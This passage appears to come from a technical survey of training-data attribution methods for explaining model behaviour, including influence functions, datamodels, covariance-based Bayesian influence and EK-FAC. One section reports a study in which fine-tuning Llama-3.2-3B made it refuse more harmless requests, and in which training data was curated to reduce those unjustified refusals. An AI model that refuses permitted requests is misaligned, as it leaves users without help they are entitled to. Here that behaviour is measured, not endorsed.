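The first term is the feature pathway, through which a training example changes the activations. The second is the output pathway, through which the example changes the model's tendency to refuse. LIME with fixed altered copies has only the output pathway, while a probe fitted to fixed human labels has only the feature pathway. For the one-activation probe with no penalty, the formula gives ΔW = (0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5)/4 = −0.05, close to the true change of −0.045.

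The two pathways can cancel. We can regroup the terms as

ΔW ≈ U⁻¹[ΔXᵀ(Y − XW) + Xᵀ(ΔY − ΔX·W)]

The last bracket compares the change in refusal with the change that the old coefficients would predict from the new activations. If the two are equal and the regression fits well, the coefficients hardly change, even if both the activations and the refusals have changed a lot. Reporting only one pathway would therefore be misleading.

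### Measuring the activation changes

Habibi and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model. They used 75 SAE features and measured refusal as the log-probability of an answer beginning "I can't", an opening that covers about 88% of the model's refusals. They analysed 200 fine-tuning pairs. Half were refusals of harmful requests and half were helpful answers to harmless ones.

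They considered it infeasible to differentiate the activations for every evaluation prompt with respect to 3 billion parameters, so they took one training step on each pair and measured the activations and refusal probabilities before and after it. The calculation uses no inverse Hessian, and it uses calculus only in the regression and the SAE. It estimates the effect of one more step on a pair, not the effect of removing the pair from the training data.

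To get ΔX, they multiplied the measured activation changes by the slope of the SAE and set the result to zero for inactive features. This misses features that the update switches on, for the same reason as in the ReLU example. Since they had already measured the new activations, they could have run the SAE on them and refitted the regression exactly. Fitting a regression with 75 coefficients takes very little time. The formula's main benefit here is that it separates the two pathways.

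One feature detects requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. That separation showed that refusal pairs and helpful pairs changed this feature's activation by about the same amount, but the refusal pairs had a larger effect on its coefficient because they raised the probability of refusal more.

### How much to trust the fitted model

An influence on W describes the network's behaviour only as well as the regression does. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the regression predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. The gap was larger on harmful prompts alone, at 67.3% compared with 62.6%. When refusals and compliant answers to harmful prompts were equally common, it was 63.9% compared with 50.0%.

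Individual coefficients can mislead too. The feature with the largest positive coefficient on the mixed prompts appeared to favour refusal, but in the raw data its activation was associated with fewer refusals. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the feature's coefficient offsetting others in the regression. Tracing such a coefficient to training examples would explain a side effect of the fit.

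They also tried to improve the fine-tuning data. One version removed 86 pairs by a numerical rule based on the sum of ΔW times W over all features. In another, human reviewers looked at the features that flagged refusal pairs had affected most, and removed 34 pairs whose effects didn't suit their content. A language model then judged the answers to 200 prompts:

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Refusals that were justified |
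|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| 86 pairs removed by rule | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| 34 pairs removed by reviewers | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

Training on the reviewed data scored 4.5 points higher than training on the full set, but this is a difference of only nine prompts. All 34 removed pairs were refusals, and a model trained on fewer refusals will probably refuse fewer harmless requests regardless of which pairs are removed. Habibi and colleagues used one random seed and did not test removing 34 refusal pairs at random, so we can't yet credit the gain to their method.

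The numerical rule may have done little because it counts a positive sum as a shift towards refusal. The sum is positive when a pair strengthens the coefficients in their current direction, and most of the largest coefficients predict compliance, so a positive sum doesn't necessarily mean a shift towards refusal.

### When the stand-in and the explanation disagree

A smooth score can change while the explanation stays the same. In the four-point example, removing B changes the gap by as much as removing A, but in the opposite direction, and the first word stays on top. A list sorted by the size of the influence would rank A and B equally. To find examples that could change the top word, we need the sign of each influence and how far the gap is from a tie.

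The explanation can also change while the stand-in stays the same. Suppose a third word has a score of 1.00, and removing some training example raises it to 1.20 without affecting the other two. The stand-in, the gap between the first and second words, is still 0.05, but the third word now ranks first. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in their 160M model, where one induction head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. A stand-in that tracks only that head would fall, although the network as a whole may copy as well as before. A frozen concept direction fails in the same way if retraining moves the concept to a different direction.

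Li and colleagues point out that a mismatched stand-in can give poor results even when the influence estimate is accurate. Better approximations to the Hessian won't help, so the stand-in needs its own tests:

1. Compute the stand-in and the original explanation on several versions of the model, such as saved checkpoints or runs with different random seeds. If they don't change together, choose another stand-in before tracing anything.
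2. Trace two reasonable stand-ins for the same explanation, for example with different temperatures or rivals, and compare the top training examples. If the lists differ greatly, the result depends on the stand-in.
3. For a fitted explanation, refit it on each version of the model and compare the result with the frozen fit.
4. Remove the top training examples, retrain, and recompute both the stand-in and the original explanation. Do the same for an equal number of random examples.

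Recording both numbers in the last test helps locate an error. The stand-in is at fault if it changes as predicted but the explanation doesn't, and the influence estimate is at fault if the stand-in doesn't change as predicted. For instance, when the gap in the four-point example starts at 0.15, the influence function predicts that removing A will lower it to 0.05, but retraining without A gives −0.05. The sign of the retrained gap matches the new top word, so the gap is a sound stand-in and the error comes from the influence function.

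## Measuring the change without differentiating the explanation

A smooth stand-in for the explanation can stay the same when the explanation changes. We can avoid this risk by running the original explanation on several slightly different models. This treats the explanation as a black box, a program that we run without differentiating. It only has to take in a model and return a number. For a ranking, the number can be 1 if a chosen word ranks first and 0 if it doesn't.

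The methods differ mainly in where the altered models come from, which also determines how often the explanation has to run:

| Method | Source of the altered models | Runs of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning at estimated parameters | An estimate of θ after each removal | One per removed example or group |
| Recording during training | Every step of several training runs | One per training step |
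| Datamodels | Training on random subsets of the data | One per trained model |
| Bayesian influence functions | Random samples near the trained model | One per sample |
| Checkpoint differences | Checkpoints saved during training | One per checkpoint |

### Rerunning the explanation at estimated parameters

The influence function first estimates how the parameters change, and only then uses ∇φ to convert that change into a change in the explanation. We can skip the conversion, apply the estimated change to the model, and run the explanation again:

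θ̂₋z = θ* + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

effect of removing z ≈ φ(θ̂₋z) − φ(θ*)

In the four-point example, the estimated parameters without A are (1.00, 1.05). Ranking them puts the second word first, as retraining does. For the same reason, the method can detect the effect of a ReLU unit switching off, which the derivative misses.

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) also treats removal as a change of weight, but it approximates the final result of an analysis with a Taylor expansion, which requires derivatives. If the explanation is rerun instead, only the parameters need to be approximated this way. Rerunning can also include the training data's direct effect on an explanation, for example by recomputing LIME's bins without z.

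The estimate of the parameters can still be wrong. For example, when the targets of C and D are 0.95, this method misses the change of rank, as the smooth stand-in did. A better estimate, such as one that uses the curvature of the loss without A, fixes this without changing the explanation. In a neural network, a nearly flat direction of the loss can make the estimated parameter change very large, so it is worth checking that the altered model's training loss is still reasonable before running an explanation on it.

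The main disadvantage is the amount of computation. An ordinary influence function can reuse one inverse-Hessian-vector product for every training example, but here each example needs its own product and its own run of the explanation. The IMDB dataset, with 25,000 training reviews, would need 25,000 products and 25,000 runs. Storing a separate set of parameters for each review would take about 11 terabytes for a standard BERT model, so it is better to apply each parameter change, run the explanation and undo the change before moving to the next review.

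We can shortlist training examples with a smooth approximation of the explanation, then rerun the actual explanation only for those. Testing a group of examples also takes little compute, because we can add up their loss gradients before applying the inverse Hessian. Estimating the effect of removing a hundred examples together takes one inverse-Hessian-vector product and one run of the explanation.

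### Recording the explanation after every training step

Artelt and Hammer (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, measure influence during training. They adapt Data Shapley, a method that scores a training example by how much it changes a model's accuracy when it joins the training set, averaged over the random orders in which examples could join. Artelt and Hammer replace accuracy with a number V computed from the explanation. Their algorithm works as follows:

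1. Start with random parameters and run the explanation.
2. Shuffle the training examples.
3. Take one gradient step on the next example.
4. Run the explanation again, and credit the change in V to that example.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every example, then repeat the whole pass K times, shuffling again each time.
6. Start again from new random parameters until the scores settle, and average each example's credits.

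The model has to be differentiable because gradient descent trains it, but the explanation doesn't have to be. The algorithm stores only the current parameters, the latest value of V and one running total per training example. It uses a single gradient step to approximate training with and without the example.

Within each training run, the credits add up to the change in V from start to end. When V can only be 0 or 1, the example whose step crosses the threshold gets all the credit for the jump, even if many earlier steps brought the model close to the threshold. Averaging over many runs reduces this effect, but probably takes more runs than a smooth V would need.

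The credits also measure something different from removal. Suppose we train the four-point model with a learning rate of 0.1, start θ₁ at zero, and let V be the saliency score of the first word. Averaged over the random orders, the total credits are:

| Passes through the data | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2.65 | −1.55 |

B's target of 0.9 is below the final value of θ₁, so removing B would raise θ₁ from 1.10 to 1.30. But in the first few passes θ₁ is close to zero, so both examples raise it. B's total credit becomes negative only after about 26 passes, so a shorter run gives B a positive score even though B lowers θ₁ in the fully trained model.

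Neural networks can show the same pattern. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the features of animals and plants, with and without individual examples, and compared the losses throughout training. Including "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was learning to distinguish animals from plants, but hurt once it was learning to distinguish mammals from birds. Averaging the influence of "dog" over all training steps can hide both effects.

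### Tracing the cost of a counterfactual

Artelt and Hammer applied their algorithm to counterfactual explanations. They measured the cost of recourse, which is the size of the change to the input, by adding up the absolute changes in all features.

Artelt and Hammer's algorithm would have needed far too many counterfactuals. The German Credit dataset has 1,000 loan applicants, 800 of whom are in the training set in each round of five-fold cross-validation. A hundred passes would require 80,000 runs of the explanation, and each run would search for a counterfactual for every rejected applicant in the test set. Artelt and Hammer therefore replaced the counterfactual's cost with the absolute difference between the model's two logits, |g₀(x) − g₁(x)|, which is roughly related to an applicant's distance from the decision boundary.

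Although the algorithm accepts any explanation, the experiments traced a smooth substitute, the difference between the two logits. Doubling both logits doubles this difference but doesn't move the decision boundary, so the true cost stays the same. The scores may therefore partly reflect which examples make the model more confident.

Artelt and Hammer tested the scores by removing between 1% and 30% of the training examples, starting with the most influential, and retraining a small neural network five times. They then searched for real counterfactuals, so the weakness of the logit difference doesn't affect this test. They searched in three ways: taking the nearest example with the desired prediction, searching near typical examples, and solving the usual optimisation problem. Besides German Credit, they used a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with nine numerical features, labeled by whether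 the disease had progressed.

On both datasets, removing the selected examples lowered the average cost of recourse in almost every case. Removing random examples, or the examples that Data Shapley rated most important for accuracy, often raised the cost. This supports the idea that the examples that influence an explanation can differ from those that influence the model's accuracy.

A second experiment looked at fairness. Artelt and Hammer compared the highest cost of recourse among men with the highest cost among women in the German Credit data, and found large gaps in some of the five train-test splits:

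| Counterfactual method | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest example with the desired prediction | 5.77 | 13.06 |
| Search near typical examples | 8.31 | 12.01 |
| Usual optimisation problem | 2.07 | 2.97 |

They then removed training examples in the split with the largest gap. Their method nearly always reduced the gap about as much as Data Shapley or more, and it preserved more of the classifier's predictive performance. The reduction probably didn't come only from picking the most extreme split, which could make any change look like an improvement, because removing examples at random did not significantly reduce the gap.

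Artelt and Hammer used the same test applicants to calculate the influence scores and to measure the improvement. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can find training examples behind the costs for these applicants, but not that removing those examples would help new applicants. They also have no formal guarantee for the logit approximation or for removing several examples together.

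### Regressing the explanation on the training set

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, retrain the model many times but use each retrained model to learn about all the training examples at once. They train models on random subsets of the data, record an outcome for each model, and fit a linear regression that predicts the outcome from which examples the subset contained:

φ(S) ≈ w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[zᵢ ∈ S]

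Here φ(S) is the outcome after training on subset S, and 1[zᵢ ∈ S] is 1 if the subset contains zᵢ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient wᵢ estimates how much the outcome changes when zᵢ is added to the training set. Ilyas and colleagues deliberately leave the outcome open, so it can be the value of an explanation. A given prediction probably doesn't depend on every training example, so they fit the regression with LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero.

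The four-point example has four subsets of three examples. The first word ranks first after training on any of them except the one without A. If we record 1 when the word ranks first and 0 when it doesn't, and fit the regression without the constant w₀, A gets a coefficient of 1 and the other examples get 0. This is correct, since only A affects whether the word ranks first.

Four models are enough here because there are only four examples. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data. Each model took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight could train about 40,000 a day. On new random subsets, the regression's predictions correlated above 0.99 with the expected outcomes.

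Ilyas and colleagues also used the coefficients to find small sets of training examples that a prediction depended on. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the training set, was enough to make the model's prediction wrong.

We can use the same models for any number of test images and explanations. If we save the models, we can compute new explanations later without more training; otherwise, we have to compute every explanation before discarding each model. But most people who want to trace an explanation in a large model can't train thousands of copies of it, and being able to train small image classifiers with less compute doesn't change that.

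Ilyas and colleagues measured the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class. They also considered recording only whether the model classified an image correctly, but that ignores how confident the model is, and ordinary least squares isn't designed for outcomes with only two values. The equivalent of the margin for a top-ranked word is the gap between its score and the next highest score. If the word ranks first after training on 99% of the subsets, its rank provides little information about what could change it, but the gap still varies from model to model.

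The gap doesn't have to be differentiable for this purpose. For instance, LIME can compute it using new random copies each time, because the regression averages out some of the noise.

A datamodel describes what a training procedure tends to produce, not one particular trained model, so it won't account for an explanation that is peculiar to a single training run. Coefficients estimated from random halves of the data will also tend to exaggerate the effect of removing one example from the full training set, because each example has more influence in a smaller set. For instance, if a parameter is the average of one hundred examples' targets, removing one example moves the average by 1/99 of its distance from that example's target, but with fifty examples the fraction is 1/49.

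### Averaging over nearby models

An explanation that jumps has no useful derivative at a single trained model, but its average over many nearby models usually changes smoothly. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact. It replaces the trained model with a probability distribution that favours parameters with low training loss, and estimates how the average of φ changes when one training example gets more weight.

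The derivation is short. Let ε now be the extra weight on example z in the sum of the losses instead of their average, so that removing z means ε = −1. The probability density of the parameters is

p_ε(θ) = exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − ε L(z, θ)) / Z(ε)

where Z(ε) is the number that makes the density integrate to 1. (Multiplying the density by a prior that doesn't depend on ε would leave the result the same.) The average of the measurement is

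E_ε[φ] = ∫ φ(θ) p_ε(θ) dθ

The value of φ at a given θ doesn't depend on ε. Only the probability of that θ does, so differentiating with respect to ε affects only the density:

dE_ε[φ]/dε = ∫ φ(θ) · dp_ε(θ)/dε dθ

To find the derivative of the density, take its logarithm and differentiate. The result contains −L(z, θ) and −Z′(ε)/Z(ε), and the second of these equals the average loss E_ε[L(z, θ)]. Hence

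dp_ε(θ)/dε = −(L(z, θ) − E_ε[L(z, θ)]) · p_ε(θ)

Substituting this into the integral gives the covariance identity, where the covariance is over the distribution at ε = 0:

dE_ε[φ]/dε = −Cov(φ(θ), L(z, θ))

If φ tends to be high in models that fit z well, the covariance is negative, and giving z more weight raises the average of φ. The formula contains no Hessian and no derivative of φ, so φ can be a ranking, a threshold or the output of a search.

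### The covariance identity in the four-point example

In the four-point example, the summed loss is (θ₁ − 1.10)² + (θ₂ − 1.05)² plus a constant. Under the density, θ₁ and θ₂ are therefore independent and normally distributed around their trained values, each with a variance of ½. The gap θ₁ − θ₂ has a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 1, so the first word ranks first with probability 0.520.

Let φ be 1 if the first word ranks first and 0 otherwise. Its covariance with A's loss is −0.042, so the identity predicts that removing A lowers the probability by 0.042. We can also calculate the exact probability after each removal:

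| Example removed | Predicted probability | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| A | 0.478 | 0.451 |
| B | 0.557 | 0.581 |
| C | 0.517 | 0.516 |
| D | 0.517 | 0.516 |

The predictions have the right signs, and the method finds A without differentiating the ranking. For A and B, the predicted changes are about 60% of the true ones. The identity gives an exact derivative, but removing an example from such a small dataset is a large step.

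The results for C and D show the effect of tracing an average over nearby models. Removing C leaves the trained parameters unchanged but makes θ₂ less certain, which moves the probability slightly closer to one half. The method measures this effect even though the explanation of the trained model doesn't change.

If φ is θ₁, the covariance predicts that removing A lowers the average of φ to 1.00, as the ordinary influence function does. Kreer and colleagues show more generally that, when the Hessian is invertible and there is enough data, the first term in an expansion of the covariance is the ordinary influence function, and later terms add effects of curvature.

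### Drawing the samples

For a neural network, the distribution can include many models that have little to do with the trained one. Kreer and colleagues therefore add a penalty of γ/2 times the squared distance from θ*, which keeps the samples close. To draw the samples, they start at θ* and repeat a noisy version of gradient descent:

θ ← θ − (η/2)[c · ∇L_batch(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + noise

Here η is the step size, ∇L_batch is the average loss gradient on a small batch of training examples, and the noise is normal with variance η. The constant c sets how strongly the training loss affects the samples. For the distribution above, c would equal n, but Kreer and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. If c differs from n, we have to multiply the covariance by c/n to predict the effect of removing a training example, but this doesn't change the ranking of the examples.

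At each sample, we run the explanation, compute the loss on every training example of interest, and store the results. We calculate their covariances at the end. The sampling uses gradients of the training loss but not of the explanation.

Choosing γ involves the same trade-off as choosing the temperature of a soft rank. The samples have to spread far enough for the explanation to vary, but a wider spread makes them less representative of the trained model. With γ = 10,000 in the four-point example, the gap has a standard deviation of only 0.014, and the first word ranks first in 99.98% of the samples. The predicted effect of removing A is then about one in a million, and a few hundred samples would probably show no change of rank.

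Random error is another problem. In the original example, 400 independent samples would give an estimate of 0.042 for A's effect, with a standard error of about 0.01. That is precise enough, but single examples in a large dataset usually have much smaller effects, and successive samples from noisy gradient descent aren't independent.

### How accurate and how fast the covariance is

Kreer and colleagues tested the method with the loss on test examples as φ. They trained an image network with about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and measured attribution accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). With 400 samples, the method roughly matched EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation mentioned earlier. It did slightly better when scoring a smaller part of the dataset and slightly worse when scoring a larger part. Both did better than TRAK and a plain product of gradients. EK-FAC was about five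 times faster on this small network.

The covariance method did worse on language models. On Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, its LDS was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the product of gradients, the simplest method. Kreer and colleagues got no higher than 0.110 after a wide search over settings. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling from a language model and expect better samplers to close it.

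On the largest Pythia models that Kreer and colleagues tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the covariance method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC and used similar memory. The comparison covered 400 training sequences and 18 queries. EK-FAC spent most of its time preparing its approximation to the Hessian, which later queries can reuse. Kreer and colleagues didn't retrain these models, so the experiment doesn't show that the covariance method is accurate at this size.

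Some independent evidence suggests that the covariance captures how a network works. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained a small transformer to do addition and division modulo 97, with separate input symbols for the two tasks. They computed the covariance, across nearby models, between the losses on different inputs. It was close to zero for inputs from different tasks and much larger for inputs from the same task, as one would expect if the network handles the tasks separately. This result shows that the covariance can identify inputs that depend on the same parameters, but the experiment didn't test the effect of removing training data.

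None of these experiments uses an explanation as φ. The identity holds for an explanation as well as for a loss, but it is still unknown how many samples a discrete explanation needs in a real network. For each sample, a saliency score adds only one backward pass, while LIME with 3,000 altered copies adds 3,000 forward passes and a counterfactual may need a whole search.

### Using differences between checkpoints

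Sampling nearby models isn't necessary if a training run has already saved some. Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar (2025), in *Z0-Inf*, use saved checkpoints to replace the gradients in TracIn, a method that multiplies training and test gradients and adds up the results over training. For checkpoints θᵢ and θⱼ, they approximate the loss gradient of an example x by

g(x) = [L(x, θⱼ) − L(x, θᵢ)] · (θⱼ − θᵢ) / ‖θⱼ − θᵢ‖²

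This is the shortest vector that correctly predicts the change in loss between the two checkpoints. To make it more reliable, they average it over several checkpoints j close to i, which gives ḡᵢ(x). The influence score for a training example z and a test example x is then

Σᵢ ḡᵢ(z) · ḡᵢ(x)

The method needs only the checkpoints and the losses at each one. Kokhlikyan and colleagues note that it therefore works even when the loss isn't differentiable. To trace an explanation, we can replace L(x, θ) with φ(θ) in the formula for the test example, and put a minus sign in front of the sum so that a positive score means z raises φ. Kokhlikyan and colleagues don't test this extension.

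The scores may contain little information. With a single pair of checkpoints, the score is the change in z's loss times the change in φ, divided by the squared distance between the checkpoints. The change in φ is the same for every z, so all explanations would rank the training examples in the same order, or in the reverse order. Explanations can produce other rankings only when we combine several checkpoints. If a word ranks first at every checkpoint, φ never changes and every score is zero.

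Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared the method with a reference obtained by training each model 100 times on random 70% subsets of the data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematical problems and one set of general instructions. They used 10 to 15 early checkpoints and only the last layer's parameters.

The method did best on self-influence, which is a training example's effect on the model's loss on that same example. It agreed with the reference better than TracIn or LoGra (a compressed form of the influence function) and took much less time and memory. A simple version estimates self-influence using only the variance of an example's loss across checkpoints. Self-influence is useful for finding mislabeled data, but tracing an explanation requires measuring a training example's effect on something other than its own loss.

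On that harder task, the agreement was much weaker. Among the five or ten most influential training examples, the method did better than both alternatives on two of the language-model datasets and slightly worse than TracIn on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LDS was close to zero for all three methods:

| Method | LDS on CIFAR-10 | LDS on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.020 | 0.0003 |
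| Checkpoint differences | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| LoGra | 0.026 | −0.003 |

Part of the problem is the reference, which comes from 100 retrained models. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues split these models into two halves and compared them, the correlations were also low and noisy. These results can't establish which method is best for effects on test examples, and they give little reason to rely on checkpoint differences for explanations without further tests. When the checkpoints already exist, the method takes little enough compute to be used to suggest candidate training examples, which retraining can then check.

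### Estimating a smoothed gradient with random changes

We can also create altered models by adding random noise to the parameters. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOIF*, estimate a loss gradient from K random directions u, each drawn from a standard normal distribution:

∇̃L(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ [L(θ + 2αuₖ) − L(θ)] / (2α) · uₖ

On average, this equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean loss over random changes of typical size 2α in each parameter. The gradient is still usable when a discrete explanation replaces L, because smoothing turns a jump into a slope. In the four-point example with 2α = 0.1, the smoothed version of "the first word ranks first" is 0.64 at the trained parameters. Combining its gradient with the influence function's estimate for A gives a predicted drop to 0.37, which is correctly below one half.

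Unlike the checkpoint method, ZOIF approximates the inverse Hessian. It finds the inverse-Hessian-vector product by solving an optimisation problem with similar random changes, then measures how each training example's loss changes along the resulting direction. It uses only forward passes, which saves memory. He et al. cite an earlier measurement in which computing gradients for a 13-billion-parameter model took more than 12 times the memory of a forward pass.

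When used to select fine-tuning data, the method chose data that worked about as well as data from other methods, and sometimes better. To trace an explanation, we could use the random changes only to estimate ∇φ and compute the remaining gradients in the usual way. But K random directions cover very little of a space with millions of dimensions, so the estimate may be very noisy unless we restrict the changes to a small part of the network.

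## Reducing the cost of measuring influence

Measuring influence directly takes too much computation for almost any neural network. Leave-one-out retraining needs one training run per training example. The influence function avoids those runs, but it needs the inverse Hessian. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes O(np² + p³) operations for n training examples and p parameters.

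The Hessian of a model with 100 million parameters, slightly fewer than BERT has, contains 10¹⁶ entries. At four bytes each, they fill 40,000 terabytes, while the model itself fills 0.4 gigabytes. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of 10²⁴ operations, or about 32 years on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. More efficient exact methods never store the full matrix, but Sun and Valaee (2026) point out in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* that even these can require more computation than retraining the model.

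### One inverse-Hessian-vector product per explanation

The influence formula, −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), gives the same answer whether you multiply from the left or the right, but starting from the left takes far less computation. It requires computing v = H⁻¹∇φ only once and then taking the dot product of v with each training gradient, whereas starting from the right requires computing H⁻¹∇L(z) separately for every training example.

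In the four-point example, multiplying a vector by H⁻¹ doubles it. If φ is the saliency score of the first word, ∇φ is (1, 0), and doubling it gives v = (2, 0). The dot products of −v with the four loss gradients are 0.40 for A, −0.40 for B, and zero for C and D.

One score therefore takes one inverse-Hessian-vector product, n training gradients and n dot products. An explanation with m scores takes m inverse-Hessian-vector products and mn dot products, but still only n training gradients, because these don't depend on φ. Tracing every word of a twenty-word sentence takes 20 inverse-Hessian-vector products, and tracing every pixel of a 224 by 224 heat map takes 50,176. Each product v has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model the size of BERT, 20 of these vectors take up about 9 gigabytes and 50,176 take up about 22 terabytes.

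There are two ways to avoid this. If we want the influence on a fixed combination of scores, such as the difference between two words' scores, we can differentiate the combination and need only one inverse-Hessian-vector product. If we have already narrowed the search to, say, 100 training examples, multiplying from the right takes less computation. One inverse-Hessian-vector product per example gives the change in parameters, and forward-mode differentiation then gives the resulting change in every pixel's score at once.

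Differentiating a saliency score adds little computation. The gradient of a loss takes one forward and one backward pass. A saliency score already contains a backward pass, so its gradient needs a second backward pass through the first, which takes more memory and perhaps a few times as long. But this gradient is computed only once per score, so with 25,000 IMDB reviews to compare against, even a tenfold increase would add the equivalent of only ten training gradients. Differentiating a LIME coefficient fitted to 3,000 altered copies takes far more computation, because it means differentiating the model's output on all 3,000 copies.

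### Solving for the product without the matrix

We can multiply the Hessian by a vector u without storing the Hessian:

Hu = ∇[∇R(θ)ᵀu]

The method computes the gradient of the training loss, takes its dot product with the fixed vector u, and differentiates the resulting number. For a single training example, this takes about as long as computing a gradient.

The method of conjugate gradients uses these products to find v. The vector v = H⁻¹b, with b = ∇φ, is the t that minimises

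½tᵀHt − bᵀt

because the gradient of this expression, Ht − b, is zero there. Each iteration moves t in a new direction, chosen so as not to undo the progress of earlier ones, and needs one Hessian-vector product over the whole training set. An exact answer can take p iterations, though a good approximation usually takes far fewer. In the four-point example the curvature is the same in both directions, so the first iteration lands on (2, 0) exactly.

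With a large dataset, a full pass per iteration is slow. Koh and Liang therefore preferred a stochastic recursion called LiSSA, which uses one random training example at a time:

vⱼ = b + (I − Hⱼ)vⱼ₋₁, starting from v₀ = b

Here Hⱼ is the Hessian of the loss on the example drawn at step j, scaled so that no curvature exceeds 1. If we used the full Hessian instead of Hⱼ, the first component of v in the four-point example would go 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. With single examples, drawing A or B resets it to 1 and drawing C or D raises it by 1. The average is still 2, but the standard deviation is about 1.4, so we have to average several runs to get a good estimate.

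Koh and Liang averaged 10 repeats of 5,000 steps for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. This took 50,000 single-example products, fewer than one iteration of conjugate gradients would need, and the estimates closely matched leave-one-out retraining. A single repeat was enough to find the most influential examples.

Approximation errors do more harm in deep networks. Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, flipped 20% of the labels in several text datasets, fine-tuned a RoBERTa language model on them, and used influence to look for the wrong labels. On MRPC, QNLI, QQP and SST2, LiSSA did worse than a method that leaves out the Hessian altogether, which suggests that using a bad estimate of the inverse Hessian can be worse than using none.

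Both solvers also require positive curvature in every direction, which neural networks often lack. A common fix is to use the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature because it treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, and to add a small damping term λ to the curvature in every direction. Damping stabilises the answer but also changes it. In the four-point example, λ = 0.1 reduces A's influence from 0.40 to 0.33. The reduction is greatest in flat directions, where rare features tend to be.

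For small datasets, another option is to rewrite the calculation, as Sun and Valaee do, so that the matrix has one row per model output per training example. For a two-output classifier trained on IMDB, that matrix would have 50,000 rows and take up 10 gigabytes. The rewritten calculation is exact only for models that are linear in their parameters. It is approximate for networks that stay close to their starting parameters during training, but a penalty that keeps them there lowered test accuracy in the experiments.

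### EK-FAC

LiSSA repeats its computation for each new φ. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) instead fits an approximation to the Hessian once per model and reuses it. This made it possible to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with at most 300 million in earlier work.

The approximation is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It relies on the structure of a layer's gradient. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the gradient of the weights for one token is the product of two short vectors: the input activations a, and the gradient δ with respect to the outputs. The fitting goes as follows:

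1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own curvature matrix.
2. Average aaᵀ over the data to get an M × M matrix A, and δδᵀ to get a P × P matrix S. To estimate the curvature properly, δ comes from labels sampled from the model's own predictions.
3. Treat a and δ as independent, which makes the layer's curvature a combination of A and S known as a Kronecker product.
4. Find the eigenvectors of A and S. Together they give a set of directions for the layer's weights.
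5. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions, and use it in place of the curvature that step 3 implies.

The eigenvalue correction in step 5 partly makes up for the error from assuming independence, although the directions still depend on that assumption. To compute v, we express ∇φ in the new directions, divide each component by its curvature plus λ, and convert the result back to the original coordinates.

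For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 10¹² entries, while A and S have two million in total. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, storing EK-FAC takes M/P + P/M + 1 times as much memory as storing the weights. This is three times as much for a square layer and 5.25 times as much for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. After EK-FAC is fitted, computing an inverse-Hessian-vector product takes about as long as a backward pass.

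An EK-FAC fit depends only on the model and its inputs, so the same fit can be reused for different explanations, such as a saliency score, a gap between two words or a concept direction. However, Grosse and colleagues included only the parameters of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. An explanation of where the model attends may depend heavily on the attention parameters, which they left out.

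*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that EK-FAC's accuracy score on a small language model fell from 0.612 to 0.523 when attention was left out. The drop is not substantial according to the paper, but attention made up only a quarter of the parameters. Fitting took a little over an hour with or without attention. Arnoldi iteration, an alternative that keeps only the directions of greatest curvature, gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation for each pair of examples.

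### Computing fewer training gradients

With EK-FAC, most of the remaining computation goes into the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues note that computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, and would have to be repeated for every query.

Their first remedy was to compute gradients only for the 10,000 training sequences that share the most distinctive words with the query. This biases the search towards obvious matches and could easily discard a training example like the earlier sentence about Jacques Derrida.

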